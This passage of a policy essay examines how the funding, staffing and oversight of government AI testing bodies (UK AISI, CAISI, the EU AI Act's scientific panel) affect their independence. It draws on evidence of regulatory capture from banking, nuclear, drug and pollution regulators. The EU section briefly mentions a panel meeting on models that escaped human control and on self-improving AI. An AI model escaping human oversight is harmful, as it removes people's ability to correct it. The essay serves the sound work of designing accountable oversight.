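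Ministers have since done the opposite. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) reports that the Chancellor, John Healey, promised UK AISI an additional £120 million. He did so a few days before the annual Budget, which Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* dates to 28 October. The money is just under a quarter of a wider package, which the Prime Minister's Office puts at £500 million and which also pays for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

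HM Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million has to last. If ministers spread it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute would have £100 million a year. The increase came 12 weeks after UK AISI's report on the Mythos 5 incident, so ministers evidently didn't mind the institute embarrassing a developer. The increase is weaker evidence of how they would react to a report that embarrassed them.

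Under the same package, a new AI Biosecurity Lab, separate from UK AISI, will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits can only be used on those two companies' models, and the companies can decide whether to renew them. Such gifts may be harmless at a laboratory that looks for new diseases, but they would not be at an institute that tests the two companies' models.

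### What Congress has given CAISI

The American figures are easy to misread because Congress funds programmes in two steps. An authorisation creates a programme and sets how much Congress may spend on it, and a separate appropriation provides the money. Congress can authorise $100 million a year for CAISI and then appropriate $10 million or nothing.

| Sum | Where it comes from | Can CAISI spend it? |
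|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million for 2026 | Appropriation | Yes |
| $10 million over about two years | Loan from a government technology fund | Yes, once |
| $28 million for 2027 | The president's request | No, Congress has to agree |
| Up to $15 million for 2027 | A House committee's recommendation | Not unless it becomes law |
| $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032 | Authorisation in H.R. 9363 | No, even if the bill passes |
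| $100 million a year | A withdrawn amendment to that bill, and a discussion draft | No |

CAISI received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also has a July 2024 loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, whose *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future* lists $6.2 million of the loan as committed. Transformer counts half the loan toward this year's funding and estimates the total at about $15 million. When the loan runs out, CAISI will lose about a third of its present income unless Congress makes up the difference. Representative Haley Stevens welcomed the loan in 2024 but said that investing in AI safety took "consistent and sufficient appropriations", according to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency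 response*.

Even the appropriation is weaker than it looks, because it sets a maximum for CAISI's funding but no minimum. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* describes the 2026 spending deal, in which Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research but "up to" $10 million on CAISI. Congress also barred agencies from cutting listed programmes without its committees' approval, but that rule may not help much when the listed amount is a maximum.

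The White House influences NIST's budget request before Congress sees it. The request goes first to the Commerce Department and then to the White House budget office, and both adjust it to the administration's priorities (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The 2027 request would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million, partly to test commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological threats. But the request also justifies the money as a way to spread American AI abroad and achieve "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", and it singles out Chinese models for analysis. A centre funded on those grounds has more to gain from finding faults in Chinese models than in American ones.

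The House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommended up to $15 million instead, and told NIST to fund a new chip security grant programme from that money. If the grants are large, the testers might get very little of the increase.

The authorisation in H.R. 9363 was almost as contentious. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million a year "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. Transformer also gives a procedural reason. A House rule stops bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, and CAISI's ceiling was $20 million.

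Annual funding also tends to arrive late. Congress passed the 2026 appropriation in mid-January, three and a half months into the fiscal year, and still hasn't passed a full-year budget for 2027. The stopgap law expires on 11 December 2026, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's text of the *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* continues spending at 2026 rates. CAISI can't sensibly hire people in anticipation of a budget increase that may never come.

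Presidents can also hold back money that Congress has appropriated. In August 2025, President Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before Congress had to respond. The Supreme Court let him keep most of it frozen. A president could try to withhold CAISI's $10 million, a much smaller sum, in the same way.

### Fees from banks that could leave

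A levy on developers would free an institute from these budget fights and make the companies that create the risk pay for the testing. The US Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was funded in this way, by fees from the savings and loan associations, or thrifts, that it supervised. But a lender could choose its regulator by choosing whether to be a thrift or a national bank.

Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, moved to the OTS in March 2007. It said it wanted efficiency and "a single primary" regulator, according to National Mortgage News' *Countrywide Plans Thrift Conversion*. That may have been true, but HousingWire describes another benefit. Countrywide's previous regulators made it record a loss as soon as it eased the terms of a loan. The OTS did not require this if Countrywide could persuade it that the collateral was still sound. Countrywide eased the terms of about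 2,000 loans in one month that summer, roughly twice as many as a year earlier.

The Office of Thrift Supervision was openly looking for customers. *OTS Annual Report 2007* has a photograph of the agency's new information booth, which staff took to industry conferences to talk to executives about "the value of the thrift charter".

Its biggest customer was Washington Mutual, the failed bank that it had treated so gently. The bank's fees made up 12% to 15% of the agency's budget, according to InvestmentNews' *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu*, which reported on the Senate investigation. Senator Carl Levin, who led the investigation, called this a clear conflict of interest. *Neglect and Inaction*, from the Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer advocacy group, argued more broadly that fee-funded regulators had come to see banks as customers and were reluctant to do anything that might drive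 them away.

It is harder to show that the fees caused the leniency. The heads of the OTS in those years believed in light regulation and might have been just as lenient on a fixed budget. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal et al., 2014) comes closer to an answer by comparing state and federal officials who take turns examining the same American banks, so that a bank faces both within a year or two. State examiners gave noticeably better ratings. The paper attributes this mainly to concern about the local economy and partly to thinner resources, and finds no support for the idea that examiners were looking after their own careers. So a regulator can be lenient for reasons unrelated to who pays it. The OTS still had a motive for leniency that a tax-funded agency would have lacked, and it advertised this at conferences.

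An AI levy could leave an institute even more dependent on individual companies, because only a handful develop frontier models. The OTS had hundreds of thrifts to charge and still got an eighth of its income from one of them, Washington Mutual. If five AI developers split UK AISI's planned £60 million equally, each would pay £12 million, or 20% of the budget, which is a larger share than the OTS ever got from Washington Mutual.

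Legislators can remove most of this threat by fixing the total that developers pay together, rather than the fee each one pays. If five developers each pay a fixed £12 million and one leaves Britain, the institute's budget falls from £60 million to £48 million. If the total is fixed at £60 million instead, the remaining four pay £15 million each and the institute loses nothing. The remaining developers would then share an interest in lobbying for a smaller total, but no single developer could cut the institute's budget by leaving.

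A levy should probably not rise with a developer's sales. The Office of Thrift Supervision charged thrifts mainly by the size of their assets, so it earned more as they lent more.

### Fees that companies can't avoid

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission works roughly on the fixed-total principle. Congress requires it to recover nearly all its budget from the industry, and each operating reactor pays more than $5 million a year. When a plant closes, the others have generally covered its share. No plant can switch to a friendlier regulator. The fees go to the Treasury, and Congress decides each year how much the commission may spend, so a utility that paid late or threatened not to pay would gain nothing.

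The compulsory fee stopped utilities from putting pressure on the commission by withholding payment, but they could still go to Congress. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the subcommittee that set the commission's budget, thought it was regulating too heavily and threatened to cut that budget by about a third. Two years later the commission introduced an inspection scheme that relied more on performance data from the plants. It had other reasons for the reform, as the plants had become much more reliable by then, but Domenici later took much of the credit in a book.

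The commission also charges around $300 an hour for many reviews. Applicants complain that this gives it no reason to hurry. In 2024 Congress ordered a much lower rate for companies that want to build advanced reactors. If an AI institute charged for each test, it would face the same suspicion whenever it asked for more time.

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a fee with each application for a new medicine. The fee is now more than $4 million, and fees cover about two-thirds of what the agency spends on human drugs. In return, the agency promises to finish most reviews by set deadlines. The law authorizing the fees lapses every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates new targets with the companies. The companies have bargained mostly for faster reviews, and review times roughly halved during the 1990s, which helped patients as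 well as shareholders.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, examined whether the deadlines also did harm. It found that approvals bunched up in the last two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in those two months had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. They had 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black box" warning, the most serious kind.

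Those numbers rest on few cases, because very few drugs leave the market for safety reasons. The plausible range for the first figure ran from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA officials replied in the same journal that the researchers had the wrong dates for some drugs, and that the differences were no longer statistically significant once the dates were corrected. Carpenter and other colleagues returned to the question in 2012 with more data and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. I think the effect is probably real, but I would not rely much on the 5.5 figure.

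When developers pay for an AI testing institute, the payment itself is less of a risk than what they want in return. The most obvious request is for testing to finish early. A deadline does less damage to a testing institute than to a drug regulator, because the institute doesn't have to approve anything when time runs out. It can list the tests it didn't finish, as UK AISI did with GPT-6 Astra. But legislators should set the deadlines themselves and keep them out of any negotiation over money.

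Britain and the EU already charge technology companies for supervision. Ofcom recovers the cost of its online safety work from large platforms, and the European Commission charges the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act. Meta and TikTok challenged the Commission's fee in court and won in September 2025, because the Commission had set out its method for calculating the fee in the wrong kind of legal act. The judges let the fee stand for up to a year while the Commission corrected the mistake. An AI levy would need a formula that can withstand similar legal challenges.

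### A budget outside the yearly round

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress tried to protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) from pressure by both the companies it regulates and Congress itself. The CFPB gets its money from the Federal Reserve, so it doesn't have to ask Congress for funding each year. Its director requests what the bureau needs, up to a cap that the 2010 law creating the bureau set at 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation.

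Payday lenders argued that this was unconstitutional because only Congress may appropriate public money. In May 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the argument by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is simply a law that names a source of public money and the purposes for which an agency may spend it, and the 2010 law did both. Congress could probably fund an AI institute in the same way.

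About nine months later, the government began to cut off the bureau's money. In February 2025 Russell Vought, the acting director newly appointed by President Trump, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the coming quarter because it had about $712 million in hand. He also told staff to stop most of their work. In July Congress cut the cap from 12% to 6.5%, which lowered the most the bureau could draw that year from about $823 million to $446 million. The change needed only a simple majority in the Senate because it was part of a budget bill.

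In November the administration went further and argued that the bureau could draw only on profits from the Federal Reserve, which had made none since 2022. A federal judge rejected this argument in late December, and in January 2026 the bureau asked for money again.

The arrangement worked for more than a decade, including years when many in Congress wanted to shrink the bureau but lacked the votes to change the law. It failed once the president, Congress and the bureau's own head all wanted to shrink it, and few safeguards would survive such agreement. Vought's refusal is the more useful lesson because it didn't require a vote. A law for an AI institute could make the transfer automatic, on a fixed date each quarter, so that a hostile director would at least have to leave the money visibly unspent.

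A fair argument against protecting an institute's budget is that an institute nobody can defund may spend years on tests no one needs before legislators find out. A five-year funding guarantee, up for renewal halfway between elections, would give testers time to run long experiments and still make them justify the money.

### Paying pollution auditors from a common pool

None of these cases isolates the effect of who pays, since the regulators also differed in their laws, leaders and industries. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes much closer to isolating it. The state required heavily polluting factories to have a yearly audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

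Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for some factories. They describe the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They split 473 factories at random into two groups. One group carried on as before. In the other, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Engineers then repeated the measurements at some of the factories, without telling the auditors in advance which ones. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

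Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in their smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors were therefore falsely reporting that at least half of all the factories complied, and many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory that should have failed. In response, the factories cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest factories.

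This is the best evidence available that paying inspectors differently makes them more honest. Random assignment, the flat fee and the repeat visits all started at the same time as the central pool, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the pool. A government that copied only the pool might get a much smaller effect.

UK AISI and CAISI already have some of the safeguards the experiment introduced, since no developer chooses them or pays them per test. The findings apply more directly to the private auditors that the FRONTIER Act would license. If developers could pick and pay those auditors, their reports might understate problems, as the 7% figure from Gujarat did. Random assignment would be harder to arrange than it was in Gujarat, which had plenty of firms that could measure smoke. Only a few organisations can test a frontier model well, and some of them already work closely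 with one developer.

A government institute could most easily borrow the repeat measurements. It could pay an outside team to redo perhaps one in ten of its tests, chosen at random after the institute had filed its results. Model tests are harder to repeat exactly than chimney probe readings, so two honest teams would sometimes get different results, and a single mismatch would be weak evidence of dishonesty.

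## Pay, conflicts of interest and the revolving door

An outside team can repeat an institute's tests, but it can't easily tell whether the institute chose the right ones. That choice depends on the judgement of the staff, many of whom learned this work at the companies they now test.

UK AISI treats these careers as a strength. Its leaders include former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers and its chair, Ian Hogarth, a former technology investor. It also lists technical staff from "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs", but doesn't say how many of them came from developers or how it handles any shares they still own.

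People who have trained a frontier model know things that are hard to learn elsewhere. They can often tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because the testers set it up badly. They also know what records a developer keeps, so they know what to ask for.

A tester's past job at a developer is a good reason to check for conflicts of interest, but it doesn't prove that the tester is biased in the developer's favor. Some people leave because they have lost faith in the company, and may judge it more harshly than someone who never worked there.

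### Shares, future jobs and shared assumptions

Developers pay their staff partly in shares, which people often keep after they leave. A tester who still holds £1 million of a developer's shares loses £10,000 if an unfavourable report takes 1% off the company's value.

The terms on which a recruit left an AI developer can matter as much as the shares they hold. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit documents to take back shares that departing staff had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the condition after the news site Vox revealed it, and said it had never taken anyone's shares. An institute that asked recruits only about their shareholdings would have missed this condition.

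Hopes of a future job are harder to detect than bribes. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that a bribe requires an agreement, which a whistleblower can expose. Officials who want a job need no agreement, because they can see for themselves whom the industry hires. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic within months of leaving government in February 2025. There is no public evidence that she favoured the company while in office, and her institute had recently published critical findings on Claude's safeguards.

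Loyalty to former colleagues, part of what Kwak calls cultural capture, is even harder to detect. Testers who trained at developers may also adopt the developers' list of dangers without realizing they have made a choice. Hiring some testers from other fields, such as aviation safety, would probably help.

### What officials did before they changed jobs

The best evidence of favouritism comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) studied 1,023,669 applications. Within each technical speciality, the office assigns applications to examiners roughly at random, and supervisors rarely check the decisions closely. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to law firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points.

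Examiners might have joined those firms because they admired the firms' work, so Tabakovic and Wollmann looked for other signs of job-seeking. Examiners were also 6.2% to 11% more generous to other firms in the same postcode as their eventual employer. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations, which suggests that the inventions were weaker.

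Securities lawyers mostly did the opposite. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. They had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007, and 31% later left for private law firms.

SEC lawyers who later joined firms that often defended clients against the agency had achieved tougher results while at the SEC. Moving from the median to the 75th percentile on the study's measure of how much a firm specialised in such cases was associated with 28% more in damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

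Some outcomes were weaker, however, when these lawyers worked in Washington or joined firms with many former SEC staff. The researchers also couldn't see the cases the SEC decided not to bring, much as outsiders can't see the tests an institute decides not to run.

A smaller part of the study is more relevant to hiring from developers. In 195 lawyer-case pairings, lawyers who had joined the SEC from private firms got much the same results as their colleagues. This is mildly reassuring, although a lawyer from a private firm probably has less at stake in any one defendant than an engineer has in the developer they used to work for.

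*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used online CVs to trace 34,064 people who had worked for American banking regulators. More of them left for the private sector when enforcement was severe, whereas fewer should have left if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. Banks may have wanted people who understood the rules that regulators were enforcing. But the study compares whole states and years, so it can't show how an individual examiner treated a future employer.

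*Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) called the research on SEC staff inconclusive, and *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) argues that the revolving door's effects differ between agencies. This may be partly because future employers can see good work more easily in some jobs than in others. A securities lawyer can demonstrate skill by winning a hard case in public, but a patent examiner gets little credit for refusing a weak application.

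Model testers do both kinds of work. Finding a clever way around a model's safeguards makes a tester more attractive to developers, so ambition should make testers look harder for faults. But they drop tests and soften conclusions in private, and the patent study is probably the better guide to that work.

### Deference at the New York Fed

Regulators can also go easy on a company when they have no prospect of getting money or a job from it. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises some of the largest American banks, asked the finance professor David Beim why it had failed to see the financial crisis coming. According to ProPublica, Beim found that examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, and that managers weakened findings to reach a consensus. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to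 remove the remark, but he refused.

The New York Fed then hired more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who started in October 2011 and worked inside Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed dismissed her after about seven months, and she sued, alleging that it had punished her for standing by her finding.

Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. In one, her boss spent much of 40 minutes trying to persuade her to change her conclusion. In another, an examiner worried that pressing Goldman over a deal might discourage it from disclosing similar deals in future. Yet the law required Goldman to give the New York Fed any information the Fed asked for.

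The New York Fed (2014) "categorically" rejected the allegations. It said that it had dismissed Segarra only for poor performance, that she had no earlier experience as an examiner, and that senior staff had taken her concerns seriously. It had also reorganised its supervision after Beim's review. Truthout's *High Level Fed Committee Overruled Carmen Segarra’s Finding on Goldman* reported that the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, told senators a committee had "fully vetted" her finding. A judge dismissed her lawsuit because the facts didn't fit the statute she sued under, and did not rule on whether she was right.

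The recordings are good evidence of how the examiners talked about Goldman but weaker evidence of why Segarra lost her job. The examiner's worry about disclosure would be more reasonable at UK AISI, because developers can stop sharing information with it.

Segarra had offered to submit her finding and let her superiors overrule it. An institute could make that its normal procedure by having the lead tester file a conclusion and any manager who disagrees add a signed note with reasons. It could also move lead testers between developers every few years, as the New York Fed tries to do with its examiners.

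### What British and American rules require now

| Conflict | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Civil servants declare holdings that their position could affect, and the department can tell them to sell | Officials may not work on a matter that would affect the value of their shares, with an exemption for small holdings of publicly traded shares |
| Former employer | Civil servants declare the conflict, and the department decides what they may work on | Officials normally stand aside from matters involving a former employer for one year, unless their agency lets them take part |
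| Next job | Senior officials, and some junior ones, need approval for new jobs for up to two years after leaving | Officials stand aside while seeking a job with a company. They can join it at once, but may never represent it to the government on a matter involving it that they personally handled |
| Seconded staff | Secondees normally follow the department's conflict rules | Ethics laws cover people on formal loan from universities and nonprofits, but mostly not contractors |

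The American rule on shares is stricter because breaking it is a crime. An institute could require all its testers to sell their shares in developers. The main difficulty is that shares in a private company are hard to sell, since the company often decides when staff may sell them. A recruit might have to wait months for the next chance to sell, and could avoid working on that developer's models until then. American officials who sell to avoid a conflict can apply to defer the tax on their gains, which makes the rule easier to accept.

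Recusal is harder for the people in charge. If UK AISI's scientific leaders could never work on models from their former employers, the institute would lose senior expertise on two of the largest developers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A narrower rule could bar them from choosing the tests or approving the report, but let them suggest where to look for faults.

The White House apparently used a blunter rule at CAISI, treating a past job at an AI developer as proof of bias. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, reported that the White House removed Collin Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) gives the Commerce Department's version, that Burns was still being brought on board when the department decided to go "in a different direction". If the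 Post was right, the White House removed Burns even though he could have recused himself from decisions about Anthropic.

American law lets most officials join a developer immediately, but senior bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they recently oversaw. PBS reported that Sheila Bair, a former head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, wanted a lifetime ban on such moves. It also reported that Amit Seru, who helped trace bank regulators' careers, doubts that the revolving door is the main problem.

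A tester barred only from joining Anthropic could still have a reason to please OpenAI, since patent examiners also favoured firms that might have hired them but didn't. A ban on joining any developer would remove that reason, but would rule out most of the private employers that want a tester's skills.

Waiting periods also help protect secrets. In 2014 a former New York Fed examiner who had joined Goldman obtained confidential documents from a former colleague, and New York State's regulator later fined Goldman $50 million. A tester who moved to a developer could take the institute's private test questions. A one-year waiting period would give the institute time to replace many of them.

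### Temporary fellows and expert posts

Some people who work in government are paid by an outside employer. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would apply to "temporary fellows", which it defines as fellows, contractors, consultants and anyone else who works for an agency without being a federal employee.

Before a fellow did any AI work under the act, the fellow and the head of the agency would have to certify that the fellow would not perform "inherently governmental functions", which are tasks that only officials should do, such as making binding decisions for the government. The agency would send the certificate to the White House budget office and to congressional committees within 30 days. Each year the agency's inspector general would count the fellows and record who paid them, what they did and whether everyone had followed the rule.

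The bill doesn't bar a developer from paying a fellow. Running a test or drafting a report may not count as an inherently governmental function if an official approves the result. A developer's employee might therefore lawfully do much of the work on a rival's model, or even on the developer's own. The audit would reveal who paid, but perhaps only months after the report is published. An institute could prevent this by refusing secondees paid by any developer.

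The bill would also let NIST hire up to 30 technical experts under a special authority, instead of 15, and would extend that authority to the end of 2035. CAISI would have to share these posts with the rest of NIST, but even a few would help. According to Modern Action, the bill was still in committee at the end of August.

### How much strictness an institute can afford

Conflict-of-interest rules require people to give up money for a job that already pays less than working at an AI developer. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of federal pay scales at around $250,000, a fraction of what AI companies pay. In 2025 UK AISI advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000, including a special allowance. Without the allowance, the top salary would have been less than £70,000, and the people the institute was trying to hire could earn several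 times that at a developer.

Keeping staff is difficult even without new restrictions. Lucca and colleagues found that 88% of people who became bank regulators in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. Better-educated staff left sooner. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that waiting periods could deter talented recruits, and note that the prospect of a better job may make examiners work harder.

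An institute can reduce the cost to departing staff by paying them while they wait. Suppose a tester earning £145,000 is offered £300,000 by a developer but must wait six months to start. Without pay, the wait costs the tester £150,000. If the institute keeps paying the old salary, the tester loses £77,500 and the institute spends £72,500. Ten such departures a year would cost the institute £725,000, or about 1% of UK AISI's £66 million.

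A waiting period before joining a developer seems acceptable if it applies only to staff who recently led tests or approved reports on that developer's models. Extending it to every junior engineer would deter more recruits and prevent relatively little extra favouritism, because junior staff have less influence over what the institute publishes. If strict rules left too few people who understood the models, the institute would have to accept more of the developers' own results.

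## Oversight boards, advisory committees and inspectors general

Rules on share ownership, waiting periods, publication deadlines and test plans filed in advance work only if someone outside the institute's management checks that people follow them. Governments use four kinds of outside check.

| Kind of check | Who appoints the members | What papers they can demand | Do they publish? | Who has to reply? |
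|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board that directs the body | Usually a minister | All the body's own papers | Usually an annual report, sometimes minutes | Nobody, because the board makes the decision itself |
| Committee that advises it | Usually the body it advises, or that body's ministry | Whatever the body chooses to show, unless a law grants more | It varies | Nobody, unless a law says so |
| Inspector general or national auditor | In the US, the president with the Senate's consent, or for some agencies the agency's head; in Britain, the monarch after a Commons vote | Nearly all the agency's records | Yes, apart from secrets | The agency, on each recommendation |
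| Parliamentary committee | Legislators | Papers and witnesses, but British committees can't force ministers to hand over papers | Yes | By convention, the British government replies within two months |

UK AISI has a chair and an advisory board, but no board that directs it. Ten days after announcing the institute's new name in February 2025, Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. He also wrote that he had "instructed" it to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere. These choices may have been sensible, but a directing board would have had to agree to them or object.

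### Who checks UK AISI

The AI Security Institute's advisory board dates from 2023, when the institute was still a taskforce. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* described the board's members as figures from industry, academia and national security. Some, including the director of GCHQ, already worked for the government. The institute names only one member on its website, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and doesn't appear to publish the board's minutes or advice. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the board asked why the institute presented no evaluation of a named developer's model for most of 2025.

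Secrecy is a poor excuse for not publishing an advisory board's terms of reference, membership and minutes. The Ministry of Defence publishes all three for its own AI ethics panel, though one of the ministry's most senior officials chairs it.

UK AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, has to declare outside interests under the code for board members of public bodies, but his position is not secure. The appointment that began in February 2025 ran for ten months, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. The new vice-chair, Jade Leung, is also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, which the Cabinet Office says will "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth. She is not an outside check on the institute, though she may be a useful voice for caution on the taskforce.

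Select committees of MPs are more independent, because MPs elect their members and the committees publish their findings. In 2024 the science committee reported that some developers had refused the institute access to their models before release, despite an agreement at the November 2023 summit. Rowe's *MPs on AI* records that the committee called on the next government to name those developers.

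A committee still depends on the institute agreeing to appear. On 7 September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, that its July request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute had then offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. De Zoete gave evidence on 13 October, after policy executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *AI adoption, safety and governance*, 2026). He appeared alongside the Cabinet Office's top official. Under long-standing government rules, civil servants speak for their ministers when they appear before committees, so a director could not easily tell MPs that a minister had blocked a report. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, appeared earlier that afternoon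 and was under no such restriction.

The July 2026 reorganisation also made it less clear which committee is responsible for UK AISI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examines the business department and its public bodies, but the institute is now in the Cabinet Office. Ministers have cooperated so far, but a less friendly government could tell the committee that the institute is outside its remit.

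Ministers can also reply without saying much. When the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to the AI minister about regulation, the minister replied within a week with a copy of an article he had written for The Times (Narayan, 2026). On 30 November, Byrne told Andy Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence, and asked whether developers would accept the prime minister's new principles on AI. Burnham described his talks with the companies but didn't mention the redactions, according to the transcript Byrne published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

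The National Audit Office could examine UK AISI more closely than any committee could. Its head serves a single ten-year term and has a legal right to see departments' papers. But its studies assess whether a department spent money well, and the law bars it from questioning the merits of policy. It could ask why UK AISI paid for tests and never published the results, but it probably couldn't say that ministers were wrong to keep them secret. It doesn't appear to have published a study of the institute.

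### Why nobody has audited CAISI

In the United States, the Commerce Department's inspector general has authority over every programme in the department, including CAISI, and must report problems to both the Commerce Secretary and Congress. ExecutiveGov reported that the inspector general found that CAISI's parent body, NIST, had not effectively managed a national database of software flaws, and that NIST had begun reforms.

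The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General has apparently not examined CAISI. Its *Office of Audit and Evaluation FY 2026 Work Plan* (2026) lists no project on the centre. The plan came out in March, before the White House removed Collin Burns and the administration stopped CAISI's reports, so the omission is unsurprising. But the office's dozen newest publications as of early November didn't mention CAISI either. One announced an audit of a different government test laboratory, which works on the phone network for emergency services.

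CAISI's small budget may be part of the explanation. The auditors choose optional projects by risk, and CAISI's $10 million is less than a thousandth of the roughly $11 billion the department spends each year. An auditor looking for large sums at risk would rarely get to CAISI, even though a softened report on a frontier model could do more harm than a badly run grant. Auditors must carry out the projects that a law requires, regardless of size, so an AI institute needs a statute requiring that it be audited.

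The Future of AI Innovation Act would create an annual check on temporary fellows, but that check would not reveal that a manager had softened a conclusion. According to congress.wiki's summary, the bill also requires reports from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor.

GAO can make an agency's disagreement public. It reviewed how federal agencies handle AI, made recommendations to 19 agencies and published each one's position. Ten agreed. The White House budget office disputed one recommendation because it had recently acted, and GAO published a reply maintaining the recommendation. Agencies must also tell Congress within 180 days what they have done about GAO's recommendations. An institute under this system could still ignore advice, but it would have to report that in writing.

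### The European panel and its alerts

Only the EU has a check of this kind designed for advanced AI. Article 68 of the AI Act creates a scientific panel to advise the AI Office. Article 90 lets the panel send the office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model belongs in the Act's highest-risk class but has not been listed there.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025) sets out the detailed rules for the panel. The Commission appoints up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. They may not work for a developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and their declarations of interest are public. The AI Office helps run the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The office can also dismiss an expert who breaks the independence rules.

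To see a developer's documents, the panel needs a rapporteur (the member in charge of a task) and the support of a third of its members, or 20 of 60. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and must give reasons if it refuses. If it agrees and the Commission gets the documents, only the rapporteur and two other members may read them.

An alert needs a simple majority, or 31 of the 60. If the evidence comes from a developer's confidential papers, at least 28 of those who vote for the alert have to trust three colleagues' account of papers they can't read themselves, and cautious scientists may well refuse to do that.

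The office has two weeks to act on an alert or close it, but it can pause the deadline by asking for more information. The regulation requires it to give the panel reasons for refusing a request for papers, but not for closing an alert. The regulation also doesn't clearly require anyone to publish alerts. The panel's opinions are normally public, but the Commission can withhold those that contain trade secrets or concern the EU's "strategic interests". The panel could probably reach the public more easily through a hearing. Any three members can ask the chair to arrange one, and the Commission must publish its conclusions.

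The European Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026 and says the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped human control, the monitoring of models, and AI that improves itself. By early November, the Commission had not mentioned any alert from the panel. This is weak evidence about the panel's willingness to raise one, because the panel was only five months old and the office's main powers had applied for only three months.

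The independence rule bars experts from having contracts with developers, but it doesn't clearly cover experts whose employers have them. One panel member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models before release by agreement with developers. Barring such people would make the panel look more independent, but it would also exclude some of the few outsiders who have tested unreleased models.

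### The reactor committee's letters

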